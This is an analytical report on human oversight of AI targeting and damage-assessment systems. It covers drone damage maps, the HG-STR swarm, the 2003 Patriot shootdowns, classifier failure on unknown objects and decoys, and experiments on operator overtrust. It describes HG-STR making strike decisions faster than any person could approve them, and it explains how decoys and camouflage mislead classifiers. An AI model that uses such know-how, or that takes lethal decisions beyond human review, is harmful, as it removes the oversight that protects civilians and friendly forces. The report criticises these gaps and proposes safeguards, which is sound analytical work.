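|---|---|---|
| Average size, damage test | 178 kilobytes | 14 kilobytes |
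| Errors in damage class | 30.00% | 41.33% |
| Average size, question test | 14.4 kilobytes | 1.9 kilobytes |
| Errors on road condition | 3.33% | 9.44% |
| Errors on yes/no questions | 38.89% | 24.44% |

The amount of data sent fell by about 92 percent in the damage test and 86 percent in the question test. On the 450 test images, the damage model made about 186 mistakes instead of 135, and errors about roads nearly tripled. Hewawiththi and colleagues call the increase in errors negligible beside the faster transmission, which is hard to accept. In the question test, the overall error rate barely changed and yes/no answers improved, so removing detail sometimes helps.

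The researchers assumed a clear radio link, on which the smaller message saved less than a tenth of a second per image. That hardly seems worth 51 extra mistakes. The case for compression is much stronger at 10 kilobits per second, where the same damage image would take 142 seconds to send and the reduced map would take 11.

The map would show an operator where the software had marked a building as ruined, but not whether the building was really ruined. Reconstruction at the receiver wouldn't change that.

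The team planned to study satellite links next. Field practice has moved more slowly than the research. At CURSE'26, two years after CLARKE's first deployment, teams still uploaded their full image maps, and running the analysis close to the drone was only a recommendation.

### The Air Force wants faster advice on striking again

The US Air Force is paying for research on the military version of this problem. Its research laboratory in Rome, New York, has invited proposals for a four-year project on targeting, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force asks industry to improve targeting by speeding-up decision making*. The laboratory expects to spend nearly half a billion dollars, mostly in contracts of $1 million to $25 million, and companies can submit ideas in yearly rounds until November 2028.

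One of the project's five areas is combat assessment, which should help commanders decide whether to strike again or change the plan. The software has to combine several sources, handle noisy and low-quality data, and run on a small network. Combining sources is sensible because readings from a radio receiver or heat sensor can contradict a camera's images.

Another area covers tracking and targeting hundreds of moving objects, and there the published summary mentions humans in and on the loop for choosing targets and weapons. It doesn't mention them under combat assessment, although a wrong assessment can trigger a second strike, much as misidentifying a target can trigger the first. The call describes what the Air Force wants, so it is not evidence of how well such software works.

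### HG-STR and the damage still needed

A Chinese research project called HG-STR combines assessment and attack more tightly. In *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) simulated a swarm whose radio network keeps breaking apart. Each drone maintains its own picture of the battlefield as a graph, in which linked points represent drones, targets and areas to search. The software stores earlier observations of things the drone can no longer see. It also selects which target to attack and sets how much of the swarm's resources to use.

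IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* adds that each target's entry includes how much more damage is needed to destroy it. The journal's abstract doesn't mention this value, and neither account explains how the software updates it after a strike.

The software could update its figure for the damage a target still needs by subtracting the expected effect of each bomb, without observing the target. It could also estimate that figure from a camera image, which would introduce the errors seen with CLARKE. In the invented example below, a target needs 100 points of damage and each bomb that hits delivers 50.

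| What happened | Damage really still needed | Estimate | The swarm's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bombs hit | 0 | 0 | Moves on, correctly |
| One bomb hits and one misses, but the software counts both | 50 | 0 | Leaves a working target behind |
| Two bombs hit, but smoke hides the effect of the second | 0 | 50 | Bombs a wreck |
| Two bombs hit, but the attacker loses its link before reporting | 0 | 100 in the other drones' memory | Starts a second attack |

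The last row follows from HG-STR's memory, which lets a drone continue under jamming without messages from the others but also keeps information that has become false. A single wrong value can affect other targets too, because a bomb sent to a wreck cannot be used on them.

In simulations, task completion was 37.14 percent higher than with conventional rule-based methods, and the swarm succeeded in 94 percent of missions even with a very short radio range. IBTimes UK also reports a test in which ten drones destroyed every assigned target in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres, and a claim that the method has the potential for a "100 per cent kill rate". A simulator can give the software the exact condition of every target, so these figures measure how well the swarm acts on its information, not whether a real drone could obtain that information through smoke or whether the assigned targets would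 be the right ones.

In military doctrine, an analyst advises on whether to strike again and a commander decides. According to IBTimes UK, HG-STR makes a decision in 6.6 milliseconds. A 5-kilobyte picture takes 4 seconds to arrive at 10 kilobits per second, long enough for HG-STR to make about 600 decisions. An operator could therefore review a second strike only if the software had to wait for approval. Waiting for approval would be impossible in areas cut off from human command, where the researchers suggest such swarms might operate.

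The civilian and military systems leave people in very different positions:

| | CLARKE at CURSE'26 | Hewawiththi and colleagues | HG-STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is sent | Full images to the data manager; labels and maps to emergency managers | A reduced map of labels | Selected information between drones; reports to people not described |
| What a person can inspect | The data manager can compare labels with images | Where the software placed each label | Not described |
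| Override | The data manager can correct or withhold results | Not tested | Not described |
| Record | Images and labels at the ground station | Not described | Not described |

### How far hurricane evidence applies to war

Software that assesses disaster damage works under easier conditions than an attacking swarm would face. Buildings don't move, a map shows their outlines, and nobody tries to deceive the camera. Manzini and colleagues advise pilots to fly around midday or under cloud to reduce shadows, which a military unit under fire can seldom do. CLARKE's error rates therefore can't serve as estimates for a battlefield, where smoke may hide the target and crews may use smoke or fake debris to make an intact vehicle look destroyed.

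Decoys create a different problem, because the error occurs before the damage assessment, when a decoy is mistaken for a real target. If a drone blows up an inflatable tank, the report that the object is destroyed is correct, and even a sharp picture of the remains may support it. But a commander who counts the decoy as a destroyed tank will underestimate the enemy, however accurate the damage software is.

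Military damage is in some ways easier to assess than flood damage. A swarm has a record of which weapon it used and where it aimed, and it may have a clear picture from just before the strike. Unlike a flooded house, a vehicle can also provide later evidence that it was not destroyed, by driving away or resuming transmissions.

Some weaknesses are likely to carry over to war because they aren't specific to hurricanes. A blurred or compressed image can change the label, and software trained mostly on damage may find damage where there is none. The wartime equivalent of CLARKE's intact road is a vehicle that the bomb missed. If the training images are mainly of wrecks, a shadow across the intact hull could cause the software to label the vehicle "destroyed".

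For disaster work, Manzini and colleagues recommend models that give reliable bounds on the damage instead of a single label. When smoke blocks the view, a swarm could likewise report that a target still needs "between 0 and 50" points of damage. The operator would then know that another look was necessary, and the software could hold back the next bomb until the drones had looked again. Some damaged targets would escape in the meantime, so commanders would have to decide before take-off how long the swarm should wait.

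## The Patriot shootings of 2003 and pre-loaded threat libraries

A drone that reports "armoured vehicle" has compared its camera image with a threat library, the classes, signatures or target data that people loaded before the mission. The best official evidence of how such a library can fail comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Crews of the American Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, twice mistook an aircraft from their own coalition for an enemy missile and destroyed it, killing three people in total.

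### A Tornado on its way home

A Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from Britain and the United States.

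The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado. Their display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

A person made the final decision, so the crew were in the loop. But the symbol, which gave them a class and a direction, was much like a conclusion-only report. The inquiry describes only one check on it, the IFF query.

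The stored description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so it was broad enough to match a Tornado descending towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A broad description also catches missiles that nobody expected, but the broader it is, the more friendly aircraft it matches.

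If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had concentrated on generic threats rather than on false alarms. If the target had been a real missile, a crew that waited to see whether the classification changed might have been killed.

### What no reply can prove

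The IFF check failed on both sides. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the crew got no warning of it in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could send encrypted queries, known as Mode 4, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. If a power failure shut down the Tornado's equipment completely, the missing codes would have made no difference, but the inquiry judged that their absence made the accident more likely.

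The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought this might also have made it harder to obtain the codes.

A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a missile, a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder and a friendly aircraft using codes the battery lacks would all fail to reply correctly. The Patriot software also used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a target as a hostile missile. A crew who saw the missile symbol and then checked for a reply could easily count the missing reply twice.

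Friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made this worse. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement. If just 1 percent of the friendly flights had failed to answer, they would still have outnumbered the missile engagements by more than 40 to 1.

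The same figures show how an error can be rare among all friendly flights but common among the targets that crews fire at. Patriot crews shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. If only the nine missiles and the two aircraft are counted as targets, friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of them.

The board still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for the actual war.

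US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed their rules, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. The British list is more useful to weapon designers because transponders will sometimes fail.

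### Two batteries agree near Karbala

On 2 April 2003, eleven days after the loss of the Tornado, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation.

One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the air defence command centre, which marked the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending. The reports seemed to confirm one another, and the operators became "increasingly confident" that they were all tracking one hostile missile. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant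 Nathan White.

The batteries were in different places, so they provided two views of the aircraft. Their agreement would have been strong evidence if their errors had been unrelated, but the errors may well have had a common cause, since both crews used the same type of equipment. Central Command's summary doesn't explain either error.

This case also weakens the idea that better communications would have solved the problem. Unlike the crew in Kuwait, who knew too little about what others could see, the crews near Karbala shared their conclusions and became more certain of a mistake. The Karbala crews needed information that could contradict their conclusions, such as a record of where the Navy's aircraft were flying.

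### Changes after the shootings

The official recommendations covered the aircraft, the network and the role of the operator:

| Problem | Change recommended or reported |
|---|---|
| A crew could fly with broken IFF and not know it | The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure |
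| IFF performed badly across the coalition | The Defense Science Board called for a repair of Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft |
| Batteries were isolated | The US Army added satellite radio links between battalion coordination centres and higher headquarters |
| The software misclassified aircraft | The US Army changed the software to improve identification, classification and the matching of tracks |
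| Operation was largely automatic | The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training |

This account of the US Army's changes comes from its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, which lists only some of them. The listed changes don't include more operator control, although the Army stresses realistic training.

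The board was right to combine operator control with new displays. The crew in Kuwait already had the power not to fire but no reason to use it, and a second approval button would not have given them a reason.

Air defences still shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American fighters on 1 March 2026, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The statement does not identify the cause, so the incident isn't evidence that a stored threat library failed.

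### How a classifier handles an object it has never seen

People programmed the Patriot criteria as explicit rules. A drone's image classifier learns its classes from labelled pictures, but it also compares each object with a fixed list. DARPA therefore rules out designs that rely only on such a list.

A basic classifier calculates a raw score, z, for each class on its list, then turns the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. For a list of three classes, the confidence in "tank" is:

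p(tank) = e^z(tank) / (e^z(tank) + e^z(carrier) + e^z(lorry))

The percentages for all the classes add up to 100, so the software has to divide its whole confidence among them. The formula has no share for "none of these". The following invented scores show what can happen when a combine harvester, which is not on the list, drives into view:

| Object in view | Raw score for tank | Raw score for carrier | Raw score for lorry | Reported result |
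|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 8 | 5 | 2 | Tank, 95% |
| Combine harvester | 3 | 0 | −3 | Tank, 95% |

The harvester scores 5 points lower than the tank in every column, so it looks less like each item on the list than the tank does. But softmax depends only on the differences between the scores in a row, and these are the same in both rows, so both objects get 95 percent for "tank". This figure means that the object looks much more like a tank than like a carrier or a lorry, but an operator will probably read it as a 95 percent chance that the object is a tank.

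Many detectors avoid part of this problem by scoring each class separately or by including a "background" class, so that they can leave an object unlabelled. This prevents some false alarms, but if the list of classes doesn't include ambulances, the software may ignore an ambulance as it would a hedge.

### Decoys, captured tanks and ambulances

Unfamiliar objects are only part of the difficulty. Some objects match the library very well and the label is still misleading:

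| Object | Likely result | Source of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Inflatable tank | "Tank" | Its makers copied the features that identify a tank |
| Captured tank with a new crew | "Enemy tank" | The shape reveals the model, not who is driving it |
| Tank under a new kind of cage or netting | Another label, or none | The training pictures show an older outline |
| Ambulance built on an army lorry | "Lorry" | The library has no class for ambulances |

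A sharper camera may expose a cheap decoy, but it won't show which side is using a captured tank. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so even correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 doesn't establish whether it is friendly. The software needs other information, such as painted markings or the reported positions of friendly units. But markings can be hidden or copied, and a missing position report, like a missing IFF reply, doesn't prove that a tank is hostile.

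Camouflage causes the opposite error, because a known vehicle stops looking like its pictures. Developers can broaden the class to include tanks under cages, nets and branches, but it then starts to include farm sheds and covered trailers, much as the Patriot's broad criteria included a descending Tornado.

Leaving out protected objects is the easiest of these mistakes to make without noticing. A company that builds a library of threats has an obvious reason to collect thousands of pictures of tanks, but little reason to collect pictures of ambulances, school buses or water tankers. Tests that contain only military vehicles won't reveal the gap. A library meant for targeting needs classes for things the drone must not attack, and enough pictures of them for the drone to tell them apart from military vehicles.

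### Teaching software to answer "unknown"

In the harvester example, softmax discards the size of the raw scores, which could serve as a warning. The highest score was 8 for the tank but only 3 for the harvester, so the software could answer "unknown" whenever the highest score is below 5. Other methods measure how far an object's features are from those of the training pictures, or train the software on a large collection of miscellaneous objects labelled "other".

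These methods are useful, but they can't recognise everything that is new. A network trained to separate tanks from lorries only needs to learn what distinguishes the two, such as a long gun barrel. A harvester's unloading pipe resembles a barrel when swung out, so the harvester's score for "tank" might rise to 8. A decoy or a captured tank would also pass, because it is supposed to look familiar.

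Developers also have to decide how readily the software should label an object "unknown". Suppose a swarm detects 1,000 objects, of which 20 belong to no listed class. The software labels 90 percent of these 20 "unknown" and wrongly gives the same label to 5 percent of the other 980.

| | Flagged as unknown | Given a listed label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 objects outside the list | 18 | 2 |
| 980 objects on the list | 49 | 931 |

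Only 18 of the 67 flagged objects, about 27 percent, are really new. Sending the operator a 5-kilobyte picture of each flagged object takes about four and a half minutes at 10 kilobits per second and about 45 minutes at 1 kilobit per second. If nearly three out of four warnings are false, the operator may stop asking for pictures. A stricter threshold would produce fewer warnings, but more than two unlisted objects would then receive an ordinary label.

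A published detection rate also depends on which unknown objects the testers chose. Software that easily rejects aeroplanes and cows may fail to reject a harvester, and no test can include objects that nobody thought of. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how the software will perform in a new region, where both the vehicles and the landscape may be unfamiliar.

An object labeled "unknown" isn't necessarily civilian, since a new type of missile launcher would be as unfamiliar to the drone as a harvester. The cautious rule is for the drone to hold its attack and send a picture to a person. When jamming makes that impossible, the drone has to let the object go, even though it will sometimes be a launcher. Commanders need to accept that risk before take-off, or someone will be tempted to disable the "unknown" label because it keeps interrupting missions.

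### When five drones agree

A swarm seems to offer another solution, since five drones can look at an object and vote. Suppose that each drone chooses between "tank" and "not a tank" and is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority is wrong only when three, four or five drones are wrong at once:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five drones each make a mistake 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.9 percent of the time. If the drones share one library and always fail together, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, so the four additional drones add no verification.

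Real swarms probably fall between these extremes. Viewing an object from different angles and distances makes some of the drones' errors independent, but a gap in the library affects every drone. In the next table, each of the five drones still misjudges 10 objects in 100. The number of those mistakes that all five share varies, and the rest are independent.

| Mistakes shared by all five, per 100 objects | Majority is wrong | A unanimous report is wrong |
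|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |

A unanimous report is wrong about once in 59,000 times if errors are fully independent, but about once in 60 if there is one shared mistake per 100 objects. In the row with five shared mistakes, unanimous reports are less reliable than majority reports as a whole, because a shared mistake always produces a unanimous vote.

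Adding drones doesn't remove the mistakes they all share, so in the same row, a swarm of a hundred would still be wrong about 5 percent of the time. Adding one observer that fails for different reasons, such as a heat sensor or a person with a picture, would help more.

The operator's screen should therefore show how many independent sources support a report. "Five drones, one library" would be less misleading than "confirmed by five drones" and would take no more data to send. Before deployment, developers could estimate the shared errors by showing several drones the same objects from different angles and counting how often they make the same mistake, though the estimate would not cover objects missing from the test.

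### Old information about places

Target data can also be a list of places, such as enemy bases. A building may look the same from above after its use changes from barracks to clinic. A drone that finds the expected building at the expected coordinates has confirmed the building's location, but not that it is still a military target.

The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may be a case of this kind, but the public evidence does not yet establish the cause. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article reprinted in The Straits Times. The article reports that Pentagon investigators found outdated imagery, flawed intelligence and excessive reliance on AI among the contributing factors. The Pentagon had not released the investigation when the article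 appeared in mid-October 2026, so outsiders could not check how much each factor mattered.

Whatever the investigation concludes, it would make sense to store the date on which someone last verified each target and have the software stop proposing the target after a set period. A date takes up only a few bytes. Commanders would lose some legitimate targets whose entries had expired, and analysts would need time to renew the rest, so the period should be shorter for a building in a town than for a bunker in a desert.

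### Newer pictures and more versions

The usual remedy for an old library is newer data. Ukraine has opened a dataset of over 6 million labelled objects to British firms, which can use it to train recognition software on vehicles as they look in the current war. This should help the software recognise vehicles with new cages, nets and paint far more than photographs from peacetime exercises would.

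A large collection of labelled objects may still include few examples of rare ones. If one labelled object in 10,000 were an ambulance (an invented proportion), 6 million objects would include only 600 ambulances, and many of those might be the same vehicle in successive frames. A drone trained on Ukrainian fields may do worse in a desert or a port. If several companies train on the same collection, their drones may share its gaps, so agreement between two manufacturers' drones would be weaker evidence than it appears.

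Retraining in the field shortens the delay between seeing a new vehicle and recognising it. Scaleout's chief executive would like to release several versions within a day. Each version needs testing, because a network that learns a new type of vehicle can get worse at recognising an old one. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence already keeps a separate set of test pictures, and a developer could run every new version on such a set before release. The set also needs updating with pictures of new vehicles, or the test won't measure how well the network recognises them.

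Jamming can interrupt updates to the threat library as easily as it can interrupt video. The Patriot battery in Kuwait was short of both communications equipment and Mode 1 codes. A drone that has been out of contact since morning may still be using that morning's library, so a swarm could contain several versions at once. If three drones report "tank" and two report "tractor", the two may be the only ones with the update that corrected this misidentification, and a majority vote would overrule them.

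The operator can deal with this only if each report identifies the version that produced it. A two-byte identifier can distinguish 65,536 versions and takes up 1 percent of a 200-byte report. A complete identification would also cover the mission's priorities and the confidence threshold, because changing either can change the result even if the network stays the same.

Version numbers are useful during a mission as well as in an investigation. If testers discover mid-mission that one version mistakes harvesters for tanks, the ground station can mark every report from that version as doubtful before anyone acts on it. Without version numbers, an operator could not tell which of the tanks on the map to doubt.

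Investigators also need the old version, since its version number is of little use if the file has been deleted. Assuming 10 megabytes per version and five versions a day, a year of versions would take about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. If the original image also survives, investigators can run the old version on it again and check whether it produces the same label.

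## Experiments on people who check machine judgements

Human oversight of a swarm depends on someone noticing when a report is wrong. The Patriot crews failed to notice, but accidents are a poor guide to how often people catch such errors, because investigators mostly study the errors that people missed. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and control when the machine is wrong, so they can measure how often people notice.

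### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to decide whether a simulated drone should fire a missile. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Each picture was marked with either a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants could look at it for as long as they wanted while trying to remember which mark it had carried.

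Participants could therefore look again, but this didn't help because the evidence was in the mark. An operator with a sharp picture of a lorry's left side has much the same problem if the red cross is on the right side.

After the participant's first answer, a robot gave its opinion. It had introduced itself by saying that it could process such images but might make mistakes. In reality, it disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, whatever the right answer was. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire. Nobody told participants the right answers during the task.

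| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The rates of change combine right and wrong first answers. These can be separated for the laboratory group by assuming that first answers were as accurate in rounds with a disagreement as in the rest. Under that assumption, of every 100 disagreements, 72 followed a right answer and 28 a wrong one. People changed 58 answers and ended up with 54 right, so they must have given up 38 right answers and corrected 20 wrong ones. They therefore gave up about 53 percent of their right answers in response to advice that contained no information.

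The same arithmetic gives 70 percent for the online group, but it also implies that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite, so the assumption probably fails for that group and the 70 percent figure is unreliable.

When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was just as random. An operator who already suspects a tank and then receives the report "tank" may likewise become more confident without good reason.

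The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, one version was a plain machine that displayed "enemy" or "ally" in a text box, similar to a drone that reports only its conclusions. People changed their minds in 65.1 percent of disagreements with this machine, compared with 67.9 percent for a talking humanoid.

Participants were less willing to change a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". People may therefore be more likely to accept bad advice to hold fire than bad advice to shoot. This tendency would help protect bystanders, but it could endanger a pilot whose software has labelled a working air-defence battery "destroyed".

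Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military identification. It tested memory under mild pressure, and the participants were not soldiers.

### Whether deferring was a mistake

These people may have had good reason to trust the machine. When a person and a machine disagree on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the more accurate one is more likely to be right. The online participants believed that was the robot, rating its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9.

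Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them. That would have been hard. A robot that is right 90 percent of the time would disagree with a person who is right 72 percent of the time in about 32 percent of rounds, or roughly four in 12. The random robot disagreed in six, only about two more.

When contradicted, the laboratory group gave up an estimated 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. The next table applies these rates to machines of different quality.

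| Machine's accuracy | Person alone | Person after hearing the machine | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 63% | 50% |
| 66% | 72% | 72% | 66% |
| 90% | 72% | 86% | 90% |

The same deference that lost these people 9 points would have gained them 14 with a good machine. But in the bottom row, the result is worse than the machine's own because the person sometimes overrules the machine based on a poor memory. A commander may therefore reduce accuracy by adding a human check to a very accurate detector if the checker has almost nothing to look at.

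Above all, then, the operator needs to know how accurate the machine is in this place and on this day. Nobody can learn that on the job without feedback, and a drone operator may approve a strike and never find out what was in the vehicle.

Holbrook and colleagues propose making people think before they see the machine's answer, or showing the answer only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. Their own participants, however, chose an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and still changed it in most cases where the robot disagreed. An operator who receives only the words "armoured vehicle" has no sensor data from which to form a first opinion.

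### Friendly or enemy aircraft in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first practised on five unobscured pictures with no time limit and got 2.65 right on average, barely better than chance.

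Respondents then completed ten harder rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and its identifying features partly or completely hidden. After answering, most respondents received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

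Respondents switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This rate is far lower than among Holbrook's participants, but the two are not directly comparable, because Horowitz and Kahn include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the respondent's first answer. If that happened about half the time, and respondents seldom switched when it did, they switched in roughly 46 percent of disagreements.

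The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that the chance of switching answers on an AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Their explanation is that people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate how well they understand it. The 16 percent figure is the least certain because few respondents had much background. Only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

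Switching answers is the right choice when the advice is good, so the researchers also looked at switches that changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This is better evidence for training operators than the curve is, because it concerns whether people followed the right advice.

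People also switched more often when they read that the adviser was thoroughly tested, although its recommendations were no more accurate. A ground station that displays "validated model" beside a label could have the same effect, even when fog has made the model useless.

Respondents who trusted AI more were more inclined to follow it, and a civilian experiment on telling real faces from synthetic ones suggests something similar. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, AI tools may mislead people more easily if they already think well of the technology. It might therefore be unwise to choose the volunteers who are keenest on AI as swarm operators.

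Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can fairly stand in for military personnel here, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to decide differently. This seems hasty, since professionals have months of practice rather than five pictures. But the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust the system, so it is not obvious in which direction professionals would differ.

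### One commander and a hundred robots

Participants in both experiments saw one case at a time. DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested whether one person could direct a large swarm of air and ground robots through a mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) firmly concludes that one person can.

The evidence comes from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days, the commander had 81 to 93 physical vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, and saw them through a virtual-reality headset as symbols on a model of the town. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Software used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload.

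| Period | Estimates | In overload |
|---|---|---|
| All shifts with data | 12,181 | 377 (3%) |
| First 35 minutes of the visitors' day, when the plan was to launch every available vehicle | 432 | 70 (16%) |
| Rest of that shift | 1,216 | 57 (5%) |

The average includes some long overloads. The longest lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. In the Swedish test, only about two minutes remained after the search, so a strike could begin and end during an overload that long.

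The workload figures are also least reliable for visual workload, the part that matters most for checking images. The commander couldn't wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model of a different task. One of the two commanders considered visual work the largest part of the load.

The only two commanders had both helped to develop the system. Other people changed the batteries and monitored safety. The system was also designed for a reliable, fast link, and when the radio network failed during one windy shift, the team spent much of the first hour and a half restarting it.

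A more basic limit is that the commanders had little to verify. Printed tags stood in for fighters, explosives and civilians, and a vehicle that read a tag looked up its number in a table and put the matching icon on the map. The vehicles therefore never had to distinguish objects that look alike, such as a tractor and a tank. Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue, but not how many false detections a commander would catch.

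One person can direct so many vehicles by commanding them as a group. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play. Shane Clark of Raytheon BBN, which led the team, said in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the operator handled the robots "as a collective, not as individuals". Group commands work for sending drones to search a street, but each target needs its own check. If 100 drones each reported one object every ten minutes, the operator would have six seconds per report, less time than Horowitz and Kahn allowed for a single aircraft.

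### Forty-eight reports and nineteen targets

How much checking the operator has to do depends on how rare targets are. Suppose a swarm looks at 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. Its detector finds 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 980 objects.

| | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 targets | 19 | 1 |
| 980 other objects | about 29 | about 951 |

The operator receives about 48 reports, and the chance that any one of them is a target is:

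(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.39

Three in five of the detector's reports are wrong, because there are so many more harmless objects than targets for it to misjudge. An operator who knows that it "finds 95 percent of targets" might expect only one report in 20 to be wrong. With the same detector, only 6 percent of reports would be right if the area held 2 targets, and 89 percent if it held 200. As with damage reports, the operator therefore needs to know roughly how common real targets are.

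An operator who only checks reports cannot find the target that the drones missed. Checking all 48 reports perfectly would remove the 29 mistakes and leave 19 targets, because the twentieth is among some 950 objects that the drones never reported.

Checking 48 pictures also takes eight minutes if the operator needs ten seconds for each. At 10 kilobits per second, a 5-kilobyte picture arrives in 4 seconds, so checking takes longer than transmission. At 1 kilobit per second, each picture takes 40 seconds to arrive and the whole set takes 32 minutes, so the operator spends most of the time waiting.

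### Approving a report and verifying it

A person can approve a report, and so allow the next step to go ahead, without verifying it. Verifying means comparing the report with evidence that could have shown it to be false. The same tap on a screen can record either action, so a log of approvals doesn't show that anyone verified the reports.

The difference shows up in the results. Here are three imaginary operators who each receive the 48 reports:

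| Operator | Real targets approved | Mistakes approved | Approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 19 | 29 | 39% |
| Sees only labels and rejects one in five on instinct | 15 | 24 | 39% |
| Sees pictures, and approves 90% of real targets and 20% of mistakes | 17 | 6 | 74% |

The second operator looks conscientious because they reject nine or ten reports. But without evidence they can't tell real targets from mistakes, so the approved list contains about the same share of mistakes as before. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that an operator is verifying reports, although a rate near zero would be a bad sign when most reports are wrong. Even the third operator approves six mistakes and rejects two real targets.

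A military could find out which kind of operator it has by inserting known false reports into training, and sometimes into exercises, and counting how many the operator rejects. It would also have to count the true reports the operator rejects, because otherwise an operator could pass by rejecting everything.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends using training, design and processes to counter automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence. An operator who receives only a label usually has no contrary evidence to ignore. Accepting the label may then be the best available guess, and training alone won't improve it. Either the design must give the operator some evidence, or a process must bring in a second source.

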